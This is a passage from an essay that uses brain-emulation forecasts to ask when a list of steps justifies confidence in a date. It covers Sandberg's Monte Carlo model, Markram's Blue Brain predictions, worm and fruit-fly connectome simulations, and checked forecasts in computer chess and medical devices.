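The steps of emulation affect one another. Better microscopes give image-processing researchers more to work on, and better image processing makes microscopes more useful. Powerful AI might speed up every step at once, a possibility that respondents in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, also raise.

To see the effect of a shared cause, suppose there is a 50% chance that governments fund a very large brain programme. With the programme, each step has an 80% chance of being ready by 2050, and without it 20%. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all three are ready is now

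(0.5 × 0.8³) + (0.5 × 0.2³) = 0.26

or 26%, about twice the figure for independent steps. The chance that none of them is ready has also doubled, to 26%. If the steps were so closely linked that they always arrived together, the chance of having all three by 2050 would be 50%. It could never be higher, so dependence of this kind can bring the median date for emulation back towards 2050 but not before it. Dependence can also make things worse. If microscopes and neuroscience compete for the same grants, one may advance at the other's expense, and the chance of having everything by 2050 could be below 12.5%.

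Steps can also depend on each other in a different way. If one can't start until another has finished, their durations add up. Three steps of 12 years each, starting in 2026, would finish in 2038 if they ran side by side and in 2062 if they ran one after another. Sandberg and Bostrom found few cases in which one capability had to be complete before work on another could begin, and inferred that the field had no obvious bottlenecks. Even so, emulation would have to wait for whichever step finishes last. They add that slow progress in one area can hold back others by reducing funding and demand for their results.

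Alstott (2014) argues in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that most forecasts of emulation cover only a fraction of the technologies it requires, and that the rest may include bottlenecks, which are technologies that develop slowly enough to delay emulation. These can be hard to spot, but he finds that even noisy forecasts can help predict them. This is plausible, because if most of the required technologies are due around 2040 and one is due around 2090, a forecaster can be wrong by 15 years about each and still identify the bottleneck.

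Leaving out a required step can make a forecast too early but not too late, because adding the step can never bring the date forward. Leaving out an alternative route has the opposite effect. Alstott's remedy is to describe the whole network of technologies in detail. But Kahneman and Tversky suspected that extra intermediate stages can make a story more convincing, so a longer list of steps will improve a forecast only if the forecaster also calculates their combined effect.

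### A hundred thousand simulated futures

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, did that arithmetic. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs and records how the results vary. Sandberg ran his 100,000 times, and in each run emulation arrived when the last of three requirements was met:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

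For the hardware date, the model picks a level of detail at random, centred on detailed models of how cells behave electrically, and calculates the computing power it requires. It then picks a budget between a million and a billion dollars. Finally, it fits an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, to a random resampling of historical data on the price of computing, and finds the year when the budget would buy enough computing power.

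The other two dates depend on when serious research on scanning begins, which each run of the model sets at some year within the next 30. Scanning then takes about 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10. Neuroscience starts from the same year, which makes the two steps partly dependent, but Sandberg gave it a standard deviation of 30 years. In one run, for instance, research might begin in 2025, scanning might succeed in 2037 and neuroscience in 2051, and emulation would arrive once hardware became affordable in 2058.

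Sandberg also tried a second set of computing data, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, and a version in which the price of computing falls exponentially for ever. These were his results:

| Assumption about computing | A quarter of arrivals by | Median arrival | Three quarters of arrivals by | Runs in which hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version, S-shaped curve | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
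| Nordhaus's data, S-shaped curve | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Exponential curve | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None |

The curve without a ceiling gives the latest dates because, Sandberg explains, it follows the slower long-term trend and misses the acceleration after 2000. He writes that such alternatives don't change his conclusions drastically, and his main conclusion, that emulation could go from very unlikely to quite likely within a few decades, still holds. But changing the shape of the curve makes the estimated date 51 years later, even though computing is the requirement with the best historical record.

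The dates in the table cover only the runs in which emulation arrives. In the main version, 20% of runs never reach emulation, so the chance across all runs reaches 50% around 2072 rather than 2064. With Nordhaus's data, the median for successful runs is 2059, but more than half of all runs never reach emulation, so there is no overall median date.

The failures in the table are all failures of hardware. Sandberg assumed that someone will eventually find a way to turn a scan into a working model, and called this assumption optimistic. He saw no way to estimate the chance that it is false, so he left that chance out. A reader who gives emulation a 60% chance of being possible in principle, and otherwise accepts the main version's 80%, should put the chance that it ever happens at 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. Because this is below 50%, that reader also has no median date.

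These conditions are easily lost. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* credits the 2008 roadmap with an estimate of about a 50% chance of emulation by 2064. The date comes from Sandberg's 2014 model, and it assumes that emulation arrives at some point. Dropping that condition makes emulation look more likely than it is in Sandberg's model, and we don't need to appeal to ease of imagining to explain the mistake.

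Sandberg acknowledged the uncertainty in interpreting scans, a step that is easy to miss when picturing emulation. Scaling up a scanner resembles earlier engineering projects, and he compared it to the effort to read the human genome. But nobody knows in advance which past projects the interpretation of scans will resemble, so "the reference class will become apparent too late to be useful". Without a base rate, the spread of 30 years is a guess. He described all his inputs as guesses and asked readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt". In the main version, neuroscience was the last requirement to arrive in 35% of runs and hardware in 56%.

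Feasibility also depends on the level of detail required. Sandberg's results suggest that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it requires more than 10²⁷ million instructions per second, roughly what a model of every protein would need. The two workshop participants who thought early emulations might need levels 8 and 9 had even more detailed models in mind.

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) used scenarios to reach a similar date in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*. They built four scenarios for 2063 from the two factors they considered most uncertain: whether engineers would develop minuscule probes that can gather data inside a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive. They judged the most likely scenario to be one in which emulation exists and people use it for moderately cooperative ends. The probes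 could help with the hidden step, since they would measure living cells. But their judgement of the most likely scenario combines a technical success with a particular use of it, so it is open to the conjunction error that Tversky and Kahneman found in Istanbul. The ranking of scenarios doesn't show whether Eth and colleagues made that error.

### Is emulation an engineering problem?

Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in 2012 that emulation may be largely an engineering problem, and that its arrival may therefore be easier to predict than that of other kinds of AI. This argument does not depend on how easy the steps are to picture, because engineers can measure the resolution of a microscope, the volume it images in a day and the price of computing, and can extend the trends. Sandberg and Bostrom also thought that emulation had a well-defined goal, while AI had no clear measure of how much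 work remained. The 2026 review of forecasting methods makes the same comparison, and lists scanning resolution and simulation speed as measurable milestones.

The argument is good as far as scanning and computing are concerned. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that money can expand both fairly easily. But they expected limits in neuroscientific understanding to respond less to investment, and neither milestone in the review measures whether anyone can infer a synapse's behaviour from its image. A microscope could meet every resolution target without any progress on that problem.

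Sandberg and Bostrom also sorted the required technologies by what drives their development. The computer industry improves processors whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain, so past trends are a reasonable guide. The technologies specific to emulation, such as measuring function from images, have few researchers and weak funding, and Sandberg and Bostrom describe them as the hardest to forecast. Trends in emulation research are hard to extend because the field is still so small. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and point out that one person's arrival or departure can change the field's course.

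Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes human-scale emulation as depending on technological breakthroughs and a concerted effort to industrialise neuroscience. If so, emulation is partly an engineering problem, and its date is no easier to predict than the least predictable step it requires, unless that step finishes early. Sandberg warns that if neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, success could come suddenly, after a long period in which outsiders saw no progress and stopped watching.

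A technology can be far off even when its arrival date is predictable. For example, the exponential version of Sandberg's model gives a median date of 2115, and it depends mostly on the price of computing, the most measurable quantity in the model.

The economist Robin Hanson, who attended the Oxford workshop, went further than Muehlhauser and Salamon. He expected emulation to arrive before any other cheap human-level AI, and in 2008 he called it the most likely route to AI. Whether emulation comes first depends on how fast other approaches to AI advance as well as on how fast emulation does. Someone could expect it to come first because AI research had progressed slowly, without finding emulation especially easy to imagine.

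The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argued that emulation is at best no more compelling than other distant routes to superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than a human one. Hanson replied in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that Mandelbaum had said nothing about the other routes. That objection is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who ranks emulation first because it has a list of steps and AI does not. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, experts in 2025 gave reasons that count against Hanson's order. They thought that emulations, if they ever exist, would probably come in the distant future, after AI of general human ability, or both. Progress in machine learning is enough to explain that change of outlook, so the change doesn't show that ease of imagining had misled those who once expected emulation first.

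### When a list of steps is evidence

The Overcoming Bias post *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?* is about whether people overestimate or underestimate the probability of scenarios that are easy to imagine. It quotes the writer Will Wilkinson, who was annoyed by a political forecast built on the phrase "easy to imagine". Wilkinson points out that it is also easy to imagine that the Kaiser won the First World War. People know he didn't, so ease of imagining alone can't be what makes a scenario believable.

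A list of steps is evidence that a technology will arrive if people can produce such lists more often for technologies that will arrive than for those that won't. Imagine 100 proposed technologies, of which 20 will arrive by 2060. Suppose enthusiasts can list the steps for 18 of those 20 and for 48 of the other 80. Of the 66 technologies with a list, 18 will arrive, or 27%, so having a list raises the probability slightly from 20%. If the enthusiasts are inventive enough to list the steps for 72 of the 80 that won't arrive, then 18 of the 90 technologies with a list will arrive. That is 20%, so having a list doesn't change the probability.

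Now suppose we count only lists on which someone has already carried out every step on a small scale. Perhaps 16 of the 20 successes would pass, but only 16 of the 80 failures, so half the technologies that pass would arrive. The figures are invented, but they show why it matters whether the steps on a list have only been named or have also passed a test they could have failed, such as an attempt in a cubic millimetre of tissue.

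By this standard, the 2008 roadmap was strong evidence about some steps and weak evidence about others. Laboratories had already cut, imaged and traced small pieces of brain. But the roadmap's future milestones included a demonstration that every relevant property of a cell can be deduced from a scan. Sandberg and Bostrom adopted the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that people who design a technology they can't yet build should list its untested assumptions, along with experiments to test them. Readers who remember the path but forget the list of uncertainties will feel more confident than the roadmap justifies.

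Illustrations can have the same effect. One of the roadmap's diagrams leads from invertebrates through small and large mammals to a human emulation, with one box for each. Each step looks like the same amount of work, though the first animals have a few hundred or a few thousand neurons and a human brain has tens of billions. Liu and Writer warn in *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps*, the script of an animated guide based on the roadmap, that the task won't be easy. But an animator can draw a working emulation as easily as a sliced brain, and the drawings don't show which of them has been made.

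Fiction can make emulation easy to picture before anyone has tried any of the steps. Eth and colleagues call emulation "a staple of science fiction", and many people must have seen a character wake up inside a computer before they read about a synapse. A reader commenting on the Overcoming Bias post recommends asking where the ease of imagining comes from. If it comes from a television drama, we should trust it no more than we would trust the drama to teach us about brains. If we can't tell, we should be especially careful. No experiment has measured how much films or diagrams change the dates people give for emulation, so their influence remains a reasonable suspicion.

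The same comment describes arguing from an inability to imagine something as arguing from a failed search, which is only as strong as the search was good. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a workable route to some technology exists, and looks for one. If the search had a 95% chance of finding an existing route, its failure should reduce the probability that one exists to about 5%. If it had only a 30% chance, the probability should fall only to about 41%. The LessWrong commenter of 2010, who could list the steps to emulation but not the steps to AI, had probably run the less reliable kind of search.

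## Dates given for a simulated brain, and what happened

The best-known dates for a simulated human brain came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who launched the Blue Brain Project with IBM in 2005. He wanted to build a biologically accurate copy of the brain in software, but at first he was cautious about when it would be finished. Boston University's *Mind over matter* quotes him as saying in 2006 that the project "may not be completed in our lifetime".

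Two years later he was far more optimistic. In *Out of the Blue*, an article for the magazine Seed, Lehrer (2008) reported that Markram believed he could model a complete human brain on a single machine in ten years or less, if computing speeds kept growing exponentially and computers used energy more efficiently. Markram also expected to have a complete rat brain within two years. In *Artificial brain ’10 years away’*, a BBC News report, Fildes quoted him telling a conference in Oxford in July 2009 that "we can do it in 10 years". The quoted sentence does not include his earlier conditions about computers. Markram also said that if his team succeeded, they would send a hologram to give a talk.

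These dates fell in 2010, 2018 and 2019, and nobody had built either brain by then. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still described mouse and human brain emulation as at the proof-of-concept stage. The rat brain forecast is the clearest miss, because it was due soon after it was made and Lehrer attached no conditions to it.

### From one column to a billion euros

In 2008 Markram had a model of one neocortical column, a piece of rat cortex 2 mm long and 0.5 mm across that contains about 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses. His team used a robot to measure how ion channels, the proteins that let current through a cell's membrane, behave in cultured hamster cells. They worked out from gene activity which rat neurons have which channels, and divided each virtual neuron into about 400 compartments. They ran the column, compared its activity with experiments on rats, and adjusted the software.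 They built the column from models of typical cells, without a wiring map of any one rat, so even a perfect column would not have reproduced a particular animal's brain.

Markram wrote in 2012 that his next project would aim to simulate the entire human brain, and he likened the simulation to a flight simulator. In January 2013 the European Commission awarded this Human Brain Project about a billion euros after a two-year contest. By then Markram had been claiming for years that he could simulate a human brain within a decade, according to National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?*, and many neuroscientists were in an uproar.

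In 2014, 750 neuroscientists signed an open letter attacking the project. The project later changed its leadership and moved much of its effort into shared databases and computing tools for neuroscientists. It ended in 2023 without reaching its goal, according to *The fly in the digital machine* (2026), a sceptical commentary on more recent claims. Because of this shift in effort, the project's last years are a poor test of how far a team could have got by pursuing the original aim throughout.

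In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 brain scans would be detailed enough to run simulations that people would regard as real people. That date has not yet arrived. An AI program with human abilities would not fulfil the prediction, because Kurzweil specified a simulation based on scans. By 2025, the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show its synapses was about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers had fully checked the tracing of 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 neurons.

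### Forty years with the worm's wiring

The worm *C. elegans* offers the longest test of how much a wiring map contributes to an emulation, because biologists have had a map of its 302 neurons since 1986. They spent 15 years making it, tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. It combines parts of three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. Later maps showed that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age, so the 1986 map does not describe any individual worm.

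The map's lack of electrical measurements is a bigger difficulty, because researchers can make them directly in only one or a few cells at a time and must dissect and immobilise the worm to do so. The worm also has more than 300 neuropeptides, chemical messengers that can carry signals between neurons that share no synapse. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals often did not flow as expected from the wiring.

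OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm, from ion channels to behaviour. Its simulated worm can crawl, but signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so it can't adjust its movements to what it senses. It cannot yet follow a smell or learn. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm, with 136 neurons and 96 muscles, includes feedback from the body and zigzags towards a chemical as real worms do. That is the only behaviour its builders reproduced. They checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings, then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so the resemblance is partly a result of that adjustment.

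Recordings of worm neurons have improved a great deal. In 2023 Atanas and colleagues followed about 150 head neurons in each of some 60 freely moving worms, for 16 minutes per worm. But as of 2025 nobody had recorded 90% of a worm's neurons at once. Another team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate, from the rate at which more data improved those predictions, that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from some 8,400 worms.

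In 2013, MIRI qualified Muehlhauser and Salamon's engineering argument, noting that it is especially hard to predict when emulation will arrive without a proof of concept in an organism as simple as *C. elegans*. However, the worm may make emulating other animals look harder than it is, because many of its neurons use graded signals instead of spikes and it relies unusually heavily on signals that bypass the wiring between neurons.

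### What a fly's wiring can do

Modellers have got further with the fruit fly. In 2024 researchers published a connectome, or wiring map, of a female fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a model in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, and used each neuron's likely chemical messenger to infer whether it excites or inhibits others. The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of its predictions, according to *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026).

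In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of this brain model connected to a simulated body. The fly walks towards food, stops to groom itself, and eats. The announcement, which Human Progress reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, said the emulated brain's own circuits drove the behaviour. The Decoder reported the claim under the headline *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

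Eon Systems' more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains that the team joined existing models and chose by hand how strongly a few neurons would influence the body. Controllers trained to imitate real flies then produced the leg movements. The team included a model of the visual system, but it hardly affected what the simulated fly did. The brain model largely lacked learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. Eon warned against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

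Five months earlier, Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, who worked on Eon's fly, had published a report that distinguishes simulation from emulation. A model simulates a system if it matches the system's outputs, and emulates it only if it does so by reproducing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. By this definition, Eon's fly simulates walking rather than emulating it, because trained controllers stand in for the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

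Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want emulation to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, who had attended the 2007 Oxford workshop and was advising Eon, said he had told the company not to announce that it had uploaded a fly unless it had "damn good evidence". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted Hayworth's comment. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for agreed criteria of success. According to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, Eon's technical account only strengthened neuroscientists' objections, and some accused the company of gross misrepresentation.

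Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model brain works like a real one. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks and flies under the control of a neural network trained on recordings of real flies' movements. In *The digital sphinx*, researchers at the University of Washington connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body and trained the networks between them until the fly walked. They wrote that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain. Reviewers accepted the warning but pointed out that the researchers had not tested this. Worms move rhythmically, so their wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm. The researchers also had to choose their own training method, because Eon had not published enough for anyone to reproduce its fly.

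Minnick and colleagues ran the kind of comparison that the reviewers wanted, using a connectome that covers both the brain and the nerve cord of one female fly. They did no training and kept the settings of Shiu's model. In a simulated body, their fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources. It reached 18% when they rewired the network at random but kept the number and type of each neuron's connections, and 2% when they replayed the original fly's leg commands with its senses switched off. Both the particular wiring and feedback from the senses therefore matter.

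The researchers also tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already know, using criteria written in advance, and seven passed. Some of the failures revealed what the map lacks. For example, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not drive its target until the researchers added an electrical connection by hand. Any smell also activated 68% of the cells in the fly's centre for learning about odours, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies, until the researchers weakened one class of connections to 15% of its original strength. The simple rule they used to turn the firing of motor neurons into steps made the simulated fly turn away from the side whose legs received stronger signals, whereas real flies turn towards it.

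Here is how the main models and maps compare:

| Project | What was mapped | What was simulated | What was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat column, Blue Brain, 2008 | Ion channels and cell types | 10,000 neurons | Activity, against experiments on rats |
| Worm, BAAIWorm, 2024 | All 302 neurons, from several worms | 136 neurons and a body | Five neurons, overall activity, one behaviour |
| Fly, Shiu's model, 2024 | One brain | About 140,000 neurons | Neurons that drive feeding and grooming |
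| Fly, Eon, 2026 | The same brain | The same model, with a body | No published test of the combination |
| Fly, Minnick and colleagues, 2026 | One brain and nerve cord | 172,433 neurons and a body | 15 known pathways, of which 7 passed |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | One cubic millimetre: about 120,000 neurons, 523 million synapses | No whole brain | Tracing of a small fraction of the neurons |

*The fly in the digital machine* reports that Eon now plans to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex already mapped is about 0.2% of a mouse's brain, so a complete map would be about 500 times larger. To map a whole brain in two years, researchers would have to double the mapped volume roughly every 11 weeks, and they would then still need to find out how the cells behave.

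### Why Markram's dates failed

Markram told Lehrer that the column worked and "now we just have to scale it up". We would expect this from someone misled by ease of imagining, because anyone who has seen one column can picture a million more. Lehrer found the plans persuasive, describing them as "grounded in concrete steps" that led from a rat's brain to a robotic rat. But Markram already had the same goal in 2006, when he thought reaching it might take longer than his lifetime. By 2008 the column was running. Success on a small scale is a fair reason to bring a date forward, though hardly from beyond a lifetime to within a decade. It would also have made the remaining steps easier to picture, so the change of date is consistent with both a response to evidence and the effect of ease of imagining.

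Markram also had a reason to name an early date, whatever he believed. Ten years is soon enough to interest a funder but too far off for anyone to check the forecast before paying. In 2008 the promised brain was about ten years away, and in 2013 it still was. Fundraising could explain this, but so could ease of imagining, since the steps remain just as easy to picture however little progress anyone makes. If the estimates Markram gave in private were much later than his public dates, incentives would be the better explanation.

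Lehrer reports that Markram based his date on extrapolating computing power. Markram estimated that electricity for a simulated human brain would cost about $3 billion a year with 2008 chips. If efficiency doubled every year, the bill would fall to about $3 million in ten years, which is roughly consistent with his date. Scaling up the column directly gives a less hopeful answer. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 8.6 million times as many as the column, but ten doublings would increase computing power only about 1,000 times. The machine would still have to be more than 8,000 times larger than Blue Brain's, unless the programmers simplified the neurons.

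Computing power kept growing, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have since run simplified simulations approaching the scale of a human brain. They say that memory and the links between processors now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing speed does, and that the lack of biological data is a more fundamental limit. Markram's trend was a reasonable guide to the growth of computing power, but he was mistaken to use it to predict the date of a simulated brain, which also required measurements nobody knew how to make.

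Those large simulations can make emulation look closer than it is. In 2007 a team from IBM and the University of Nevada ran eight million simplified neurons at a tenth of real speed, and a news outlet reported in a headline that a computer had simulated a mouse brain. The simulation had only about half as many neurons as the team attributed to a mouse, and nobody had copied their connections from a real one. Markram understood the difference between running many neurons and reproducing a brain. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* reports that when IBM later claimed to have simulated a cat's brain, he called the claim a hoax. Confusing the two may have misled the public about how close emulation was, but it probably doesn't explain Markram's own dates.

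He is also unlikely to have overlooked how little neuroscientists understood. He had spent years recording from connected neurons, and told Lehrer that he could not make sense of even two of them. He wanted to build a brain because he didn't understand one, and he expected to learn how it worked by building it. That belief about how science works could have led him to an early date even if ease of imagining played no part. The worm gave him a reason to doubt it, because by 2008 biologists had had its wiring for 22 years without producing a faithful model. Far fewer people had worked on the worm than a billion euros could employ, but it was the closest thing anyone had to a base rate.

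Markram's forecasts are well known partly because they were bold and failed, so they are not a fair sample of what neuroscientists expected. Terry Sejnowski, who builds computer models of the brain, could presumably picture the same steps, yet he said Blue Brain was "bound to fail". If ease of imagining affected Markram's dates, it did not have the same effect on a colleague who knew just as well what the models would need.

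## Forecasts of medical devices, machine chess and mathematics, checked afterwards

When checked against what happened, forecasts that a whole group of specialists made on the same question are a better guide than Markram's to how specialists usually err. Such checks are rare in technology foresight, where expert panels consider which technologies will matter to an industry or a country.

Five years after a foresight exercise on the medical device industry, Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues compared the experts' judgements with how the technologies had performed (*Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, 2019). They found both false positives, where an expected success did not come, and false negatives, where a technology succeeded although the experts had not expected it to.

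Apreda and colleagues attribute these mistakes to cognitive and motivational biases, which they argue arose because the experts could not sustain abstract, "functional" reasoning throughout the exercise. Functional reasoning begins with what a device must do. A panel on diabetes, for example, might begin with the need to keep blood sugar within a safe range, then look for anything that could do this, such as a pump that responds to a sensor, transplanted cells that make insulin, or a drug that lasts a week. A panel that begins with the pump will probably spend most of its time on the pump. It may then be too confident about the pump and overlook the drug, which would be one error of each kind.

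That is close to what we would expect if ease of imagining distorts forecasts, but uncertainty alone also produces both kinds of error. Suppose experts judge 20 devices, giving ten of them a 70% chance of success within five years and the other ten a 30% chance, and these probabilities are exactly right. On average, three of the devices they expected to succeed will fail and three they expected to fail will succeed, even though nobody is biased. To show bias, researchers would have to find more errors than the experts' probabilities imply, or find that the errors cluster among devices that were unusually easy or hard to picture. Five years is also a short time in medicine, so some of the false positives may have succeeded later.

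The motivational biases are a separate problem, since an expert whose company makes pumps may predict pumps because she hopes to sell them. Apreda and colleagues also propose a method for reducing the biases, so finding biases supports the case for their method. A year later, three of them were more cautious in *Expert biases in technology foresight* (Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni, 2020), which reviewed the psychological literature, gave examples in which biases "may indeed create distortions", and called for more research.

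### When would a program beat the world champion?

In 1989 David Levy, a chess master who wrote about computer chess, asked 43 computer scientists and strong players at the World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton in what year a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, when it beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. According to MIRI, thirteen people had named years from 1992 to 1995, one had named 1997, twenty-eight had named years from 1998 to 2056, including eleven who said 2010 or later, and one had answered "Never".

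Levy had already made another forecast in 1986, when he plotted the performance ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985 and projected that the trend would reach the champion's level in 1994. Jay Whitley described this graph and some individual answers to the poll in Phelps and Whitley's *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993), a discussion in an internet chess group.

| Forecast | Year | Error |
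|---|---|---|
| Levy's extrapolation of ratings, 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, who later helped to build Deep Blue, 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Median answer in the poll, 1989 | About 2000 | About 3 years late |
| Average of those who named a year, 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
| David Levy's own answer, 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |

MIRI treats the poll as a case of experts doing worse than simple extrapolation. Programs had improved steadily for two decades, yet the participants' estimates tended to be too late, while Ray Kurzweil got almost exactly the right year by extending the trend. But Levy's extrapolation was three years too early, and the median participant's estimate was too late by about as much. Judging the method by Kurzweil's result alone means picking the extrapolation that happened to work best. The large errors came from the twelve people who said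 2010 or later, or never, and any reasonable extrapolation would have corrected those.

Levy's own answer is the oddest. He had drawn the graph, so he knew the trend, yet he named a year two decades later than it indicated. He may have thought that progress would slow as programs approached the champion's level, or he may have been unable to picture a machine winning. The poll didn't record reasons, so we can't tell.

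### A pawn and a forecast

One participant, Robert Hyatt, a computer scientist who wrote chess programs, did explain himself later. He had answered 2000 in the poll, but in the 1993 discussion he moved his date to between 2010 and 2020. For a couple of years he had been puzzling over isolated passed pawns. No enemy pawn can stop such a pawn from advancing, but no friendly pawn can defend it either, so it may win the game or be lost. Hyatt could usually tell which would happen, but his program could not search far enough ahead to find out. Two weeks before the discussion, it had been lucky to draw a tournament game after tying up its pieces to defend one.

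The availability heuristic seems to have affected how Hyatt judged this obstacle. He had spent two years on the problem and had just nearly lost a game because of it, so it must have come to mind very easily. But it was also a real weakness in his program, which gave him a reason to expect delay.

Other figures in the same discussion pointed to an earlier date. Hyatt thought that Kasparov was no more than 200 to 300 rating points above the best programs. Another contributor, Richard Title, wrote that each extra ply, meaning one more move by one player that the program looks ahead, was worth about 200 points, and that making a computer four times faster bought slightly less than one ply. If we assume that a ply needs six times the speed, and that speed doubles every 18 months, then one ply takes

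log₂ 6 × 1.5 ≈ 3.9 years

The gap of 200 to 300 points equals 1 to 1.5 plies, so programs should have closed it between 1997 and 1999. The sixfold figure and the 18 months are assumptions, and extra plies might be worth less against a champion. Still, this rough calculation from Hyatt's estimate of the gap gives a date more than ten years earlier than the one he forecast.

Hyatt had imagined how a program could win without understanding pawns as he did. He wrote that Deep Blue's tactics would be nearly overwhelming if it could look 14 plies ahead, but he doubted that it would search that deep. Four years later Deep Blue won, relying heavily on very fast search. Hyatt's mistake was to give too little weight to a possibility he had already imagined.

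Caution could explain other late answers. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (Muehlhauser, 2016). Muehlhauser's study of past AI forecasts found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the failure of earlier optimism. Chess programmers also made forecasts that were too early. *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, a newspaper column from February 1989, reports that the computer-chess researcher Hans Berliner expected a successor to the program Deep Thought to surpass Kasparov within three years. Someone who had heard such predictions since the 1950s had good reason to add a decade to their own forecasts, however easily they could picture a machine winning.

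Kasparov was no more accurate. In January 1988 a journalist asked him whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied, "No way" (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990). Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen later that year. In 1989 Kasparov still called the idea of a computer champion "ridiculous", according to *Chess and Computers*, because a machine would always remain a machine, a tool to help the player. This is an objection in principle, which he could have held even if someone had shown him every step by which a computer might become champion. He also had a title to defend, and he won both games against Deep Thought that October, as the Associated Press' *Chess King Kasparov Beats Computer--Twice* (1989) reported.

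Levy's question was also ambiguous. In the 1993 discussion, one person expected a program to win a single game in 1996 but a match only in 2020. Another agreed about the game but said a match would never happen, because no champion would play one once machines had started winning. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in 1996 and the match a year later. The participant who told Levy "Never" may also have doubted that champions would play, and some of the earliest answers may have referred to a single game.

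### Routes that nobody counted

A technology needs only one of its routes to succeed. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and F₃(t) are now the chances that each of three independent routes succeeds by year t, then

P(at least one succeeds by t) = 1 − (1 − F₁(t)) × (1 − F₂(t)) × (1 − F₃(t))

If each of three independent routes has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. A forecaster who pictures only one route and assumes there are no others will estimate 20%.

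Overlooking some routes to a technology can make a forecast decades too late. Suppose each of three routes has a 20% chance of succeeding within 20 years, with the same chance, about 1.1%, in every year until it succeeds. The median date is then 62 years away for a single route but 21 years away for the technology. A forecaster who leaves out two of the routes will put the median date 41 years too late, even if they judge the remaining route perfectly.

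The routes may not be independent. Suppose all three depend partly on cheap computers, and there is a 50% chance that computers become cheap enough. If they do, each route has a 35% chance of success, and if they don't, each has a 5% chance. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 43.4%. If the routes always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 20%, and a forecaster who had pictured only one route would still give the right estimate. Leaving out unlikely routes also makes little difference. If the two missing routes had a 1% chance each and were independent, the forecaster should have said 21.6% instead of 20%.

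A forecast that puts an invention too late does not by itself show that the forecaster failed to imagine a route to it. Some of the best-known doubts about powered flight had other causes, although it is often cited as a case of experts who couldn't imagine what was coming. In October 1903, after Samuel Langley's flying machine had fallen into the Potomac, a New York Times editorial suggested that a working one might take between one and ten million years. It extrapolated from the time birds had needed to evolve wings, a very badly chosen past rate. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. He was already building gliders and could picture the route better than almost anyone. His mistake seems to have come from poor information and discouragement, because that summer's glider had produced far less lift than the published tables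 had led the brothers to expect. They then tested wings in a wind tunnel, worked out better figures, and flew in December 1903.

### The mathematics olympiad

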